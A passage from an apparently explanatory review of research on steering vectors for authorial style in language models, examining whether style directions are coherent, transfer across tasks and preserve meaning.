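As a harder test, Popp and colleagues asked their fine-tuned model to describe one researcher's paper in another researcher's style. The classifier recognised the intended author in only 0.3% of cases, which is no better than guessing.

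They suggest that the model may have been unable to apply an author's style to unfamiliar content, or that the classifier may have been unable to recognise the style without the author's usual content. If the borrowed papers were by other people among the 203, their content also pointed to a wrong candidate, as it did when Dana wrote a recipe.

Testing the classifier on real abstracts by people who had moved to a new field could distinguish these explanations. If it failed on those too, at least part of the problem would be the classifier. The published result also comes from the fine-tuned model rather than steering vectors, so it doesn't show whether a style direction would fail in the same way.

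### Different vectors with similar scores

The two kinds of steering vector in the table had almost the same effect on accuracy for the 203 authors, but they were nearly at right angles. Their average cosine similarity was between −0.03 and −0.05 at the three layers where Popp and colleagues compared them. Two random vectors of 2,560 numbers each would be about as dissimilar.

This suggests that an author's style need not correspond to a single direction. A text can become more recognisable in several ways, just as a reader might recognise Dana's writing by its use of either "which" or semicolons. Subtraction also put the largest values in relatively few of each vector's 2,560 numbers, while the trained network spread its changes more evenly.

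But each vector improved the score by only seven or eight abstracts, so their similar results are not very surprising. Two vectors that did almost nothing would also score similarly. The two vectors might also have made the abstracts more human in general, each in a different way.

Both vectors in this comparison came from the same three abstracts by each author, so it doesn't test whether different texts by the same author give the same direction. Popp and colleagues suggest that future work compute directions from separate sets of an author's texts and compare them with directions for other authors. The sets would also need to cover different topics to test whether the direction is independent of content.

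The 21 students' texts would again be ideal for testing this. Researchers could compute one direction from a student's texts about Iraq and another from the same student's texts about marijuana, then check whether the two were more alike than different students' directions on the same topic. They would first need to subtract the average direction for all the students, because every direction would include the difference between human and machine writing, which would make them all look similar.

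### A shared component and conflicting remainders

Tran and colleagues compared directions for different aspects of an author's style, such as tone and perspective, rather than for different topics. They asked a language model to rewrite a sample of the author's writing, reversing one aspect while preserving the meaning, for example by making a funny text serious or changing the first person to the third. They then subtracted the activations for the rewrites from those for the original to get a direction for that aspect.

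The rewrites varied in how well they isolated the intended aspect. GPT-4.1 rated vocabulary as the most changed aspect in 98.5% of the vocabulary rewrites, but rated structure as the most changed in only 25.5% of the structure rewrites. It is difficult to reorganise an argument without also changing its sentences and words.

For 15 target authors, the directions for different aspects of style were all broadly similar. Tran and colleagues used principal component analysis to find and remove their main shared component. In 60% of pairs, the remainders had a negative cosine similarity, meaning they pointed partly in opposite directions. On average, a remainder was 63% as long as the original direction, ranging from 36% for tone to 83% for figurative language. If a direction has length 1 and its remainder has length 0.63, the shared part has length of about 0.78, because the two parts are at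 right angles and the squares of their lengths add up to 1.

The researchers then tested these parts as steering vectors on Reddit posts. They used Wegmann and colleagues' embedding to measure similarity to the target author. Without steering, the similarity was −0.196.

| Vector added | Similarity at strength 0.4 | Similarity at strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared component only | 0.088 | 0.267 |
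| Remainders only | −0.218 | −0.166 |
| Shared component and averaged remainders | 0.211 | 0.315 |
| Shared component and weighted remainders | 0.241 | 0.339 |

The weighting favours changes that are large and consistent across aspects. The remainders had almost no effect alone but helped when combined with the shared component. Tran and colleagues interpret the shared component as a common core of the author's style and the remainders as details of particular aspects.

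The experiment is evidence that the remainders contain useful information, but the shared component may have a simpler explanation. Every aspect direction started from the same original text, and the same language model wrote all the rewrites, so any general difference between the author's writing and the model's would appear in every direction. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the shared component may partly reflect the rewriting model.

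The calculation itself also produces some of the conflict between the remainders. The directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) are very similar, but removing the first number leaves 1 and −1, which are opposites. When several vectors share a dominant component, removing it generally leaves remainders that partly cancel. The 60% figure is therefore weak evidence that aspects of style themselves conflict.

### Applying a direction to new texts and tasks

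Tran and colleagues tested whether an author's style direction affects other people's writing. They paired posts by 15 Reddit users with samples from 15 others, for 3,600 combinations, and asked the model to rewrite each post in the other person's style. In the development tests, their best method raised the similarity to the target from −0.196 to 0.480. Little of the target's wording appeared in the results, so copying is unlikely to explain the gain.

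This is a limited success on the same-effect test. The method may have done better here than with scientific abstracts because Reddit users can have conspicuous habits, such as leaving out capital letters, which are easy to apply to any subject. The measures also differed. Moving text closer to the target in an embedding is much easier than getting it attributed to the right person out of 203 authors, and a habit that many Reddit users share can help with the first without identifying any one of them. The researchers didn't report whether the effect was the same for different topics.

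In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) studied whether style directions carry over to new tasks. They covered 36 preferences, including a formal tone, emoji, alliteration and rhyme. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B answered short questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, with and without each trait. The researchers took the difference between the average activations in the two cases as the direction for that trait, then steered the models with these directions as they summarised documents and wrote emails.

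Some directions worked poorly even on the original kind of question. Bullet points and a formal tone were among the most reliable traits for both models, while rhyme and screenplay style were among the least reliable. Steering towards some traits also made the answers incoherent.

The effects changed considerably in the new tasks, which suggests that a direction's effect depends on what the model is writing. Headings and second-person narration became much weaker for both models, while tweet style became much stronger. More traits weakened in summaries than in emails.

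The pattern would make sense if traits interact with tasks. The tests for headings and tweet style both used summaries of forum posts. Such a summary may already be about as short as a tweet and too short to need headings.

However, the experiment can't show how much of the change was due to content. A different language model judged the traits in the new tasks on a different scale, and the researchers had chosen the steering strength using the original questions. They also tested each trait on only one source of documents, so we can't compare the same direction's effect on film reviews and scientific papers, for example. A stricter test would change only the topic and keep the task, judge and steering strength constant.

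When Subbiah and colleagues added two directions at once, the average strength of the traits fell by 16 to 40 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model and method. An author's style combines many more than two traits, so it may be hard to imitate a person convincingly by combining directions for single traits.

### Whether the message stays the same

Some of the clearest changes of meaning occur when researchers treat sentiment as style. When Konen and colleagues asked their model for an anecdote about a holiday, changing the sentiment they steered towards changed the events in the story. The model described a relaxing beach trip with family when steered towards positive sentiment, and racist abuse and a physical attack when steered towards negative sentiment.

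Shakespearean English is a better test because it has less to do with what a person is claiming. This direction also came from matched texts, which paired lines in Shakespeare's English with modern versions. But when the researchers asked for a definition of happiness, the Shakespearean answer mentioned the soul and the Lord, while the modern one described contentment and a sense of purpose. Perhaps the model associates old-fashioned English with religious writing. This is only one example, but it shows that a direction can change content even when it comes from matched texts.

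Tran and colleagues measured meaning more systematically. This table shows the effect of steering the model more strongly as it rewrote Reddit posts. The third column compares the meanings of the original and the rewrite using embeddings, and the fourth estimates how far each text implies the other.

| Strength | Similarity to target's style | Similarity in meaning | Mutual implication |
|---|---|---|---|
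| 0 | −0.196 | 0.807 | 0.724 |
| 0.3 | 0.170 | 0.910 | 0.901 |
| 0.5 | 0.409 | 0.761 | 0.704 |
| 0.7 | 0.344 | 0.600 | 0.560 |
| 0.9 | 0.311 | 0.296 | 0.348 |

Moderate steering improved the style score with no apparent loss of meaning. At a strength of 0.3, the rewrites preserved meaning better than those without steering. But the style score was highest at 0.5, where both measures of meaning were slightly lower than without steering. Stronger steering reduced all three scores.

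These measures can also miss important changes. In one published example, a Reddit user argues that the footballer Wayne Rooney isn't for sale because his manager still sees a role for him. The steered version keeps the subject and the general opinion, mocking the idea that Rooney is for sale, but leaves out the reason.

Popp and colleagues used an even looser check, in which a language model judged whether an abstract and an introduction described the same research. Of the abstracts steered with the vectors from subtraction, 97.5% passed, compared with 96.6% of the neutral ones. Steering therefore didn't make the model write about a different paper, but an abstract could pass this check while exaggerating the paper's findings.

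Diallo and colleagues describe style as a "filter" over unchanged content, a view that Nini rejects. They tested only attribute style, asking 190 people to rate answers that a version of Llama 3 had produced while steered towards one of six emotions. On a scale from 0 to 7, the average rating for disgust rose from 0.75 without steering to 4.86 at the greatest strength, and the rating for fear rose from 0.85 to 4.80. Ratings for anger, joy and sadness also rose, but the rating for surprise did not.

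People can therefore notice the effect of most of these directions. However, steering towards anger also made texts seem more disgusted and sad, so the emotions were not independent. Comprehensibility was fairly stable up to a steering strength of about 0.15 and then declined.

The participants did not rate whether steering had changed the meaning. A steered answer can be easy to understand and still make different claims from the unsteered one. Researchers could test this directly by showing people both answers together and asking them to list any claim that appears in only one.
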